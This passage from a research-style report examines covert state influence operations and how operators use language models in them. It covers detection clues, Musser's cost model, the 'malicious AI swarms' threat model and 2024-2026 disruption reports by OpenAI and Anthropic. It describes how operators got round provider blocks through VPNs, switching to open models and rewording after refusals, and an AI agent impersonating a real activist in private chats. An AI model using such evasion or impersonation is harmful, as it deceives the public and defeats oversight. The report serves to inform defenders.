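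Timing can also link accounts. Operators may open dozens of them in an afternoon, post in bursts or stop for lunch at the same time, and their hours may match the working day in Moscow better than the one in Ohio. The Internet Research Agency ran a night shift to guard against this. Reused text is the easiest clue for outsiders to find. Secondary Infektion's accounts shared no followers or infrastructure that researchers could see, but the operators posted each story in several languages to mostly the same websites, often with the same forged letter. Facebook found the first few accounts in May 2019, and researchers used these habits to find the rest.

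One clue is seldom enough to identify a covert account, because genuine activists also copy one another's posts. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a hidden network, and half the network's accounts post the same text within the same hour, compared with one ordinary account in a thousand. The clue multiplies the odds that an account belongs to the network by 500, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20, so most of the accounts it flags are innocent. A second clue of equal strength, such as a shared server, raises the odds to about 25 to 1, but only if the two clues are independent. Members of a real campaign group who post together from one office would match both clues.

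Operators lose the most from removals when their accounts have followers. A troll farm may lose years of work in a day, while Secondary Infektion lost nothing because it used each account only once. In 2020, after a tip from American law enforcement, Facebook removed another network that it linked to people from the Internet Research Agency. Graphika's *IRA Again Unlucky Thirteen* counted 13 accounts and two pages, which used computer-generated faces as profile pictures and promoted a website that posed as an independent news outlet. The agency's groups of 2016 had hundreds of thousands of followers each.

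Doppelganger's operators took a third approach, expecting removals and replacing what they lost. A new web address costs a few dollars, and they could reuse a copied page design on it. They kept buying advertisements on Meta's platforms after the company exposed the operation.

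## Forecasts of how states would use generative models

The Internet Research Agency needed more than 80 people to pose as Americans, and Secondary Infektion's operators wrote English so stilted that readers mocked it. Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word, looked likely to solve both problems. From 2021, before most people had used such a model, researchers published detailed forecasts of how influence operations would change if text became nearly free to produce.

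### The GPT-3 tests

In 2020 OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got access before the public did and tested the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* reported the results in May 2021.

GPT-3 did best at writing many different short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little help. It could also turn a headline into a story, more consistently after extra training. In a small test, it rewrote news articles to fit another worldview reasonably well. It imitated the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, though the researchers could not tell whether QAnon's followers would have believed the result. With a person guiding it, GPT-3 produced credible messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups within minutes, often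 using stereotypes and racist language.

The last task was persuasion. Survey respondents read five short messages about sanctions on China that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. The share who opposed sanctions doubled. But the respondents were recruited to read the messages, so the test did not show whether the messages could attract readers on their own, which Secondary Infektion had failed to do for six years.

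CSET concluded that GPT-3 would let a skilled operator and editor produce far more disinformation, but that no existing autonomous system "could replace the entirety of the IRA", as quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). CSET also advised defenders to look for fake accounts and other infrastructure instead of trying to detect machine-written posts.

### Predicted changes in actors, behaviour and content

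OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory brought 30 experts together in October 2021 to discuss the same problem. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) built on that workshop and grouped the likely changes into three categories.

The forecasters expected cheaper propaganda to attract more, and more varied, actors, including some who could not previously afford it. They expected firms that sold influence work to gain an advantage by automating. Campaigns would grow larger, testing messages on several platforms would become cheaper, and new tactics would appear, such as chatbots that talk to one person at a time. Propagandists who did not know the target's language or culture would be able to write more credible messages. Campaigns would also be harder for investigators to find, since operators would no longer need to paste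 the same text into many accounts.

Two Russian cases show what the last change could mean. The GRU's Inside Syria Media Center was exposed after an editor noticed that its invented journalists were plagiarising one another. People linked to the Internet Research Agency later avoided plagiarism by hiring real freelance journalists, who became curious about their employer and helped to expose it. A model that wrote original articles would have removed the need for both plagiarism and freelancers.

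Some of the evidence that Goldstein and colleagues cited came from tests of text sent to government. A student submitted machine-written comments to Idaho's consultation on its public health insurance, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by citizens. In another experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often, and on others equally often. Public consultations and legislators' offices are supposed to read what they receive, so neither test shows that people elsewhere would read machine-written text.

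Goldstein and colleagues were less certain about timing. They suggested that propagandists might wait for easy tools even when the technology already worked. AI-generated faces became common as profile pictures in influence operations after websites began offering them to anyone, and Goldstein and colleagues doubted that operators would have used them as much without those sites.

### What a person and a model cost together

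CSET and Goldstein's group both expected people to work alongside language models. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much money that would save. In Musser's cost model, a person asks a language model for drafts of short social media posts, reads them, perhaps edits them lightly, and discards the bad ones. Musser took figures for wages and output from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms.

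| Variable | Meaning | Range, with midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 ($5.47) |
| *L* | Posts a person can write in an hour | 5 to 25 (15) |
| *α* | How many times faster a person can obtain and review a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 (6) |
| *p* | Share of drafts that are usable | Left open |
| *IC* | Cost of running the model for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 (about $0.01) |
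| *λ* | Chance that the model's provider detects misuse, per draft | Left open |
| *P* | Cost to the operator of each detection, mostly time spent opening a new account | Half an hour to two hours' wages ($6.84) |
| *FC* | Fixed cost, for example of adapting a model | Depends on the model |

For *n* usable posts, the three ways of working cost:

Written by hand: n × w/L

Model run by its provider: (n/p) × (w/(αL) + IC + Pλ)

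Self-hosted open model: (n/p) × (w/(αL) + IC) + FC

The division by *p* is there because a reviewer has to read the bad drafts too. Suppose an operator wants 1,000 posts, half the drafts are usable, and nobody is monitoring the model. At the midpoints in the table, with no fixed cost:

By hand: 1,000 × 5.47/15 = $365

With a model: (1,000/0.5) × (5.47/90 + 0.01) = $142

The reviewer reads 2,000 drafts and the operator saves 61 per cent. About $122 of the $142 is still wages.

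The model begins to save money when *p* exceeds 1/α + IC × L/w, which is about 19 per cent in this example. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the input ranges and found an average break-even point of about 25 per cent, with most results between 12 and 51 per cent. Almost all of that spread comes from *α*, the weakest input, which Musser based on studies of programmers using AI to write code. For a highly reliable model, the average saving was up to 70 per cent. At 75 per cent reliability, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each seem to have posted more than ten million times on Twitter in about three years.

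Models have since become cheaper and better. As an illustration, assume a 2026 model that costs a tenth of a cent per draft and produces usable drafts 95 per cent of the time. These two figures are assumptions, not measurements, and the other inputs stay the same:

(1,000/0.95) × (5.47/90 + 0.001) = $65

The saving rises to 82 per cent, but about $64 of the $65 cost is now wages. Even a free model that never failed would leave a cost of $61, because someone would still have to read each post. To save much more, an operator would have to publish posts without checking them. That would cut the cost to about a dollar but put some 50 bad posts online for every 1,000 good ones. Musser noted that networks of Twitter accounts had already posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had read the output.

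The gain is smaller for a whole operation. If writers' pay made up a third of the Internet Research Agency's budget, cutting that cost by 82 per cent would let the agency expand its whole operation by about 38 per cent on the same budget.

### Access controls and open models

A provider can monitor its users and close propagandists' accounts. In the first example above, if the provider caught one draft in 500, the cost of 1,000 posts would rise from $142 to $169. The operator could instead download an open model and run it privately. If that model were 90% as reliable, 1,000 posts would cost $157, so the provider's monitoring would add less than $16 to the operator's cost.

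Musser found that access controls deter propagandists much less when an open model is available. If the only alternative were writing by hand, a provider could drive a propagandist away from a model that was 75 per cent reliable by detecting about 4 per cent of drafts. If the monitored model and an open one are both usable more than half the time, and the open one performs nine-tenths as well, even the best monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign. Musser also estimated that spending $600 to adapt an open model would pay off after a few hundred thousand posts at most, while training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off after about 410 million. Estimates of the Chinese government's yearly output of disguised posts come close to that number, but hundreds of separate offices write them, and none would recover the cost alone.

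Open models have improved enough to make this choice realistic. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran small models on ordinary hardware and had them reply to 180 Reddit discussions as eight political personas. One of these models graded all 11,520 replies. Persona design affected the replies more than the choice of model did, and arguing with another user made the personas more extreme. The experiment showed that one person could produce and check such material without a provider seeing it, but Olejnik did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone.

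Musser's calculation leaves out the risk of exposure from using a provider's model. A provider that detects an operation can publish what it saw, which may hurt a covert sponsor far more than spending an hour opening a new account. The calculation also covers only writing, and Musser noted that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing content. For the other stages of an operation, the best evidence is what states spent on earlier media.

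### Costs and bottlenecks by medium

| Medium and example | Cost | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Forged documents: the Sisson documents and Zinoviev letter, 1918–1924 | Little more than paper and a well-informed writer | Someone with authority to vouch for them |
| Black radio: Britain's Aspidistra transmitter, 1942–1945 | About £165,000 to buy and install | A signal strong enough for ordinary sets |
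| Cold War radio: Radio Free Europe | $21.1 million in the 1969 fiscal year | Jamming and reception |
| Planted stories: the KGB's Service A | An estimated $50 million a year, out of $3 billion for all Soviet propaganda and covert operations | Newspapers willing to print them |
| Text messages: ZunZuneo, 2009–2012 | About $1.6 million | The charge for delivering each message |
| Social media: the Internet Research Agency's parent project | $12 million in 2016 | Readers beyond those who already agreed |
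| Leaked files: the GRU, 2016 | Just over $95,000, excluding salaries | A publisher with an audience |
| Cloned news sites: Doppelganger, 2022 | About $105,000 in advertising on Meta's platforms | Bringing readers to the site |

The amounts are not comparable in purchasing power, and only some include salaries. The last column is more consistent, showing in each case that the service could produce more material than it could get the right people to read, hear or believe.

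However, this evidence is biased, since it omits operations that services may never have started because they had nobody who could write convincing Tagalog or Pashto. Easier translation may therefore do more to widen the choice of targets than to increase the effect on any one of them.

### Six forecasts

The record of radio, the press and the early internet suggests six forecasts for generative models. Each is an inference, and there is a result that would count against it.

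1. **Existing units will adopt models first.** A unit that already has accounts, targets and a budget can use cheaper writing immediately, while a newcomer still has to build everything else. Goldstein and colleagues expected a wider range of propagandists, and the Internet Research Agency was itself a new company when it took up social media, so this forecast could easily fail. It would do so if most state-linked operations caught using models in the first few years came from groups with no earlier record.

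2. **Models will mostly save labour within old methods.** Operators will use them to translate, draft comments, write articles for fake news sites and make profile pictures. The Balkan news site of 1999 likewise resembled a newspaper, and the KGB's anonymous letter reappeared as the anonymous web page. The forecast fails if investigators mostly find methods that a troll farm of 2016 could not have carried out by hand.

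3. **Distribution will remain the bottleneck.** Most operations that use models should stay in the two lowest categories of the Breakout Scale. Those that go further should do so through an established outlet, a well-known person or paid advertising. If operations regularly reached large new audiences because they published more or better text, the forecast would be wrong.

4. **Infrastructure, leaks and carelessness will expose more operations than flawed text.** A public tender revealed the American persona software, internal documents revealed ZunZuneo, and shared payments linked the GRU's accounts. A model adds another possible trace, because its provider can see the operator's requests. Investigators could test this by recording the first clue in each case. They would have to decide how to count a post that contains a model's refusal message. It is a flaw in the text, but it reaches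 the public because an operator was careless, so it is best to count such cases separately.

5. **Reports to sponsors will exaggerate results.** Cold War officers did this for promotion, and Doppelganger's contractor had a financial reason to do it. Models make the easiest numbers to report, such as comments posted, much cheaper to increase. This forecast can be tested only when internal reports leak and outsiders can compare them with independent data, so evidence will arrive slowly. It would fail if the reports usually matched that data.

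6. **The most effective uses will come late.** The web had been public for 25 years when the GRU passed stolen emails to WikiLeaks. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models familiar to the public, appeared at the end of 2022. The forecast fails if an operation that depended on something only a model can do reached Category Five or Six by the end of 2027. States may move faster than they did with radio or the web because their audiences already have the necessary devices, as Cubans had phones when ZunZuneo's operators reached them.

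Musser's caution about organisations supports the first and last forecasts. Analysts in the late 2010s predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), but deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed. Propagandists may settle for a method that works well enough, and a department whose budget depends on its number of staff may have a reason to avoid labour-saving tools.

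In *Airwaves to Algorithms*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Best (2024) found that the core influence strategies of the Second World War, such as exploiting social divisions and using trusted voices, were still in use in the AI era. But Best also concluded that generative AI lowers the barriers to entry and makes false material more believable, and so gave more weight to the technology than the six forecasts do.

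### The sceptics

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears of AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation were overblown.

On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small, active minority sought them out, often because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. More false stories would not increase the number of these people or give anyone more time to read.

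On quality, they pointed out that image-editing software had long let people make convincing fakes, but many propagandists did not bother to use it. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the better fakes. AI could also help reliable news organisations. Because reliable news is so much more common, the appeal of misinformation would have to rise 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news for misinformation to gain the advantage.

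Personalised messages face a similar limit, because a model can write a different message for every voter but does not improve the advertising systems that deliver them. Simon and colleagues therefore called the cost of reaching people "a bottleneck". They also cited research that found political messages tailored to individuals had small or inconsistent effects.

Their argument is strongest against the idea that a flood of text will overwhelm a whole country, and weaker against operations with narrower aims. The Stasi needed to influence only a few votes to save the West German chancellor in 1972, and the campaign against the diplomat George Griffin needed to affect only one government's decision. Such operations depend little on what the average citizen reads. Simon and colleagues also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with strong media. The KGB, however,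 had often found it easier to place stories elsewhere.

In a footnote, they mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with large numbers of people and only then begin to feed them misinformation. They called this "entirely speculative at the moment" and did not discuss it further. Simon and Altay later repeated in *Generative AI and elections* that current concerns were overblown.

### Why the comparison with earlier media may fail

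The possibility in that footnote is the most serious objection to all six forecasts. A model can respond to what each person thinks, whereas a leaflet, a radio programme or a planted article is the same for everyone who receives it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compares older networks of automated accounts to megaphones repeating one script, and describes AI agents as "adaptive conversationalists" that learn from the replies they get.

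They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep stable identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adjust to people's responses, can work across several platforms and need little human supervision. One person could run thousands of them. The agents could map a social network, join a vulnerable community, gain followers and stay for months. They could also test many versions of a message and quickly spread the ones that got the best response. Because each would write differently and post at different hours, they might evade systems that look for accounts behaving alike.

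This would undermine the idea of a fixed distribution bottleneck. Operations have traditionally produced a message and then looked for a trusted channel to carry it, but a persona that has helped people in a forum for six months has become a trusted channel through its writing. Cheap writing would then provide distribution as well as content. Each operator in the US Air Force's planned persona programme would have managed up to ten personas, while a software agent could attend to one all day. At the price assumed above, the $2.75 that Doppelganger paid for one click would buy about 2,750 short replies, though the true number would be lower because a model must reread a conversation before each reply.

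History offers some support for this argument too. The Internet Research Agency's most tangible achievements in the United States were its rallies, which its staff arranged by writing to individual Americans and persuading them to take part. Soviet officers abroad spent much of their time cultivating a few journalists and officials. Services used such personal contact sparingly because it was slow and expensive. If models make it cheap, past operations may show only what was possible when every conversation needed a human employee.

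Schroeder and colleagues also write that operators can publish large amounts of text for the programs that collect training data for language models, in the hope that future models will repeat it. Earlier media did not have this kind of audience. Their apparent example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose many near-identical sites attract few human visitors. If the method works, a propagandist could reach people through a chatbot they already trust.

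Several things still favour the older pattern. Every agent needs an account that the platform can trace and that starts without followers, and many people ignore messages from strangers. Olejnik suggested that a persona might be detectable because it never wavers, whatever the subject. On most platforms, an agent that improves its messages through testing can observe likes and replies but not changed opinions, so it might only learn to please people who already agree with its messages.

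Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency's failure on Twitter to show that human operators were expensive and slow to adapt. But the agency's main problem there seems to have been who followed its accounts, and more posts to the same followers would not have solved it. AI agents that could enter other communities might have, but nobody has shown that such agents can win trust there on a large scale.

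Even researchers who warn about swarms include the old bottleneck of reaching an audience in their simulations. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, including Schroeder, 2026) models influence campaigns on an artificial social platform with up to 100,000 agents, where a post cannot change a simulated citizen's beliefs until that citizen has seen it. The simulation can compare campaign designs under stated assumptions, but according to the paper it does not estimate real-world persuasion.

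Schroeder's group describes the harms as conditional, and in an early version of their paper they expected human operators to keep steering swarms in the near term. If they are right about the longer term, the second and third forecasts should fail first. Investigators would find personas that no troll farm could have staffed, with large followings gained through conversation alone. Sponsors would still have reasons to exaggerate, and operators would still leave payment records.

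## What the disruption reports found, 2024–2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its first report on influence operations in May 2024. It identified five that used the company's models, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. None scored above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Nimmo, who devised the scale and by then worked at OpenAI, said the operators mixed AI-written text with human work but still had trouble reaching people credibly, LAist reported. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have since published many such reports. The 2026 reports are detailed enough to separate what the models did from what people did.

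### What an AI company sees

When operators ask a model to plan a campaign, translate an article or edit a memo, the company that runs the model can see the request, the draft and the account. It can no longer track the text once they copy it out, so its investigators have to search the public web for it, as outside researchers would. A platform such as Facebook or X usually sees nothing until someone posts, but it can then follow the material through shares, followers and linked accounts.

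OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) shows how an AI company and a social media platform can combine their evidence. OpenAI had seen Iranian users produce articles and comments in English and Spanish. It found the articles on five websites and the comments posted by more than a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Microsoft had already reported some of the websites. After OpenAI shared its data, Meta confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to Iran.

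A request to translate an article about Ukraine looks the same whether it comes from a student or an intelligence officer, so investigators examine the behaviour around it. OpenAI says its team looks for deception and hidden coordination, and uses AI agents to spot suspicious patterns and search public sources. Users often reveal who they are. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian users who got round the block with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and then named their institutions and job titles in conversations with the model.

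Anthropic says that its position often lets it stop an operation before it gets going, but several of the operations it described were well under way. The first sign it reports of one network of fake news sites dates from 11 September 2025, when almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda appeared within three minutes of one another. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so at least eleven weeks passed before it disrupted the network.

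### Chinese campaigns and their paperwork

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a case titled China's "Cyber Special Operations". It involved a user associated with Chinese law enforcement and harassment whose targets included Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li.

Li was a target again in one of two Chinese operations that OpenAI described in June. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) attributes it to what was probably the social media team of a private technology company working for provincial governments. The team's personas on X posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The team used ChatGPT to write the comments and to make comic strips about electricity prices based on a regional newspaper's reporting. The operators chose a subject Americans were already arguing about and linked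 to genuine news stories.

The same team wrote for overseas Chinese. ChatGPT refused its requests for personal attacks on Li. The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and asked for messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer to speak about American policy failures. They had ChatGPT write code to automate logins on several platforms.

The operators asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which explained how they thought about the platforms. Facebook's investigators could have seen the operators' accounts but not the plan in one report on Facebook, which recommended personas with believable daily lives, a mix of ordinary posts and paid advertising, and backup accounts in case the company removed the main ones.

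OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes users who wrote in the vocabulary of Chinese police work. One called the accounts a "water army", the Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users ordered short comments in bulk, along with cartoons that had to show President Trump and leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI used the prompts to find accounts posting the output on X, then identified others from their behaviour there. These other accounts were reposting the output, and some had claimed since late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been stolen, in posts that OpenAI's models had not written. Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other.

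OpenAI placed this campaign in Category One, and most of its posts drew little or no reaction. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI rated one of the two June campaigns a One and the other a Two, so the data-centre campaign was the Two. CyberScoop also pointed out that OpenAI is not neutral because it wants to build data centres, though the company did not claim that foreigners were driving the opposition to them.

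### An institute with borrowed experts

While investigating AI-written social media posts, OpenAI came across the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an expert community based in Israel. In August, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that very likely belonged to users in Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's articles, and to write replies to people on the newsletter site Substack. One operator also used it to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, France, Poland, Türkiye and the United States, and to summarise the channels' activity in Russian.

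OpenAI checked 36 articles that the website attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copied from other sites. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The website also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. An article on Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the nickname of a German three-party coalition. The writer had probably machine-translated a Slavic text and published the result without reading it.

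Fortune (2026) reached a listed author who did not know the site was using her name, and found that others had died before the institute existed. UNICEF denied being a partner, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

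Most of the social media posts had few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

### Dark Clark

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation that had reached established news outlets. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", is named after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre claimed to study relations between India and Latin America.

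Under Clark's name, the operators hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, most of them apparently original research by staff who did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI based its conclusion that the operators controlled the centre on reports they wrote with ChatGPT, which covered wage scales and hiring and firing decisions.

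The operators used the model mainly to write those reports to superiors. They also used it for translation and editing, and to draft forged leaks and scripts for fake recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes two of the recordings. In one, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. The other, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May, purported to come from an employee of the state water company. The speaker said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz, which the government publicly denied.

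The operation spread furthest from a school in Peru. According to the operators' reports, they posed as a regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators claimed that some schools complied and sent back photographs. A Peruvian news outlet did cover one such event. In a 2 July article about the Romeo Luna Victoria school in the Polish paper *Myśl Polska*, Mateusz Piskorski accused Ukrainian diplomats of promoting a nationalist version of history, according to Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026). A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

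Johnson reported that OpenAI rated Dark Clark a Category Five, and Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that it was the first operation at that level the company had reported disrupting. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites the politician's response as the reason for calling it the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had found. The rating fits the scale, which puts amplification by politicians in Category Five, but it depends on one politician's reaction to one story.

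The articles and the reaction are public, but the account of how the school came to hold the event comes largely from the operators. They had reason to impress their superiors, and OpenAI found that they exaggerated some successes and took credit for events they had not caused. For example, they took credit for a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs, which investigators had previously linked to an organisation called Politology. If they also exaggerated their part in the school event, a rating of Five is too high. The false recordings would still have prompted fact-checks and an official denial.

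Politology grew out of Prigozhin's influence network. Leaked documents published in February 2026 by Forbidden Stories, a consortium of journalists, show that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken it over. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation, but OpenAI did not attribute the operation to Politology.

### Bogus Bylines

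The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published almost 100 articles under the false names between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention. Their accounts appeared to originate in Iran, and OpenAI thought the work looked like a contractor's, but it could not identify the company or its client.

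Johnson gives the rating as Four. Some outlets were much harder to get into than others. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NPR, while the American site Daily Kos carried others in a section where anyone can post without review. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI did more than save the Iranians effort, because it helped them write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

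Johnson called these the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported, but an earlier Chinese operation, "Sponsored Discontent", had also been rated Category Four. It placed long articles criticising the United States in Latin American media, possibly by paying for publication. OpenAI could not establish how many people had read them.

### Outlets that states already controlled

Anthropic found that operations reached their widest genuine audiences when state media distributed their material. In Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user of Claude produced daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary company, had created and funded in 2017. Anthropic linked the user to Politology.

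The user gave Claude topics and a pro-Russian, anti-French line, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that read like a local journalist's work. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user scored the staff's articles against criteria Claude had drafted, and asked Claude whom to keep or dismiss. The user also forged letters from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry, working from original design files. When the user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the user switched to stories with anonymous sources.

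The operators also got their material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training course for journalists in exchange for airtime. Anthropic rated the operation a Four, citing the daily broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets that carried the material. The local outlets are the stronger evidence for that rating, because a station that Wagner created and paid for is one of the operation's own outlets. Anthropic began its inquiry after a tip from INPACT's investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. According to Lautman, that group had found invoices showing that Politology was paying for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions.

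Anthropic's systems detected four accounts whose users worked with Russian state media, and matched some of the output to published items. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian articles. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti published the articles, and other outlets repeated them until they seemed independently confirmed. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A contractor rewrote Telegram posts in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik and for a channel that claimed to be independent. An employee of a state-owned broadcaster produced captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air.

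Editors already ran these newsrooms, and Claude let each person produce more. One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views, and Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output Claude had helped to write. Anthropic did not assign this case a category. Much of the work was openly Russian, so the covert part was the channel that posed as local and the chain of outlets that hid where claims began.

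Three Iranian bodies used Claude for planning more than for writing posts. The Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry, had a nine-part plan for influence abroad. A seminary office in Mashhad ran a "content factory", where dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reports under personas with no visible link to them. An official at a third body, the Bina Cultural Observatory, wrote in the voice of a spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and attributed false claims to American research institutes.

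The Iranian users produced manuals, target lists and instructions for personas, work that Anthropic thought would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. They wrote in six languages and planned for twenty. Anthropic rated the three together as Category Three, but it gives little evidence that the material reached foreigners. The distribution it describes was mostly domestic, including paid campaigns on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

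### Influence for hire

Anthropic traced the network of fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 sites. Claude wrote some from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different readers. It returned every article in a fixed format that software could publish, with three or four internal links to help the site rank in search engines.

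Each site had its own account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the articles. The people behind the network registered the web addresses from France within ten weeks in 2025 and hosted all the sites together, which let investigators link them to one operator. Most articles attracted little visible reaction, and Anthropic rated the network a Two. The company suspected that the operator was working for a client with an interest in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda but could not identify one. Only 318 articles, under 4 per cent, were about Congo, though these drew the most followers in the early weeks.

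The second commercial case concerned Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold its platform as "military-grade". Claude wrote much of the software, including a system that sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, each of which behaved normally for a while before it was used in the operation. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

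Claude rewrote other outlets' stories for Malaysia Pulse, a fake news site, including articles from Russian and Chinese state media with the source removed. When Claude identified one dossier as political defamation, the user negotiated milder wording and carried on. The system's dashboards recorded millions of views for one official, but these were the seller's own figures. Anthropic found no sign that real communities had taken up the material and rated the operation a Two.

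In Kenya, one person used Claude to write batches of 50 posts praising the energy minister and predicting the collapse of the opposition coalition, and used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic investigated after OpenAI warned of a returning user on OpenAI's service. Anthropic rated the campaign a One and found no evidence of government involvement.

### Impersonating people and organisations

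An operation that Anthropic attributed with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates targeted the Muslim Brotherhood and the UN officials who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Working from a standing file of instructions across hundreds of sessions, Claude helped run about 300 influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. It also wrote testimony about Sudan that did not mention the Emirates, for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.

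Anthropic is inconsistent about the result. Its summary of trends refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the case, the company wrote that it could not confirm that any testimony had reached its audience. It rated the operation a Three. If diplomats did hear the speeches, a count of platforms would miss the most important part of the operation.

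People whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, came closest to using a model as a persona in live conversation. They had a shared AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. The agent then talked politics with his contacts, some of them inside Iran, who apparently did not know it was an AI. Because they already trusted the activist, the agent did not have to win their trust. The operators also used 51,944 archived messages to build profiles of dozens of people, and sent one invented headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic rated the operation a Two because its public material stayed on the movement's own channels, but that rating does not measure how much the private conversations influenced anyone.

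One man in Bangladesh used a program to request fixed batches of 15 false headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude, supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. A second script scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube. Anthropic found no link to the party or any state.

### The cases compared

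OpenAI reported the first five operations in the table, between June and October 2026, and Anthropic reported the other nine in September.

| Operation | Main work of the model | Main work of people | Route to the audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
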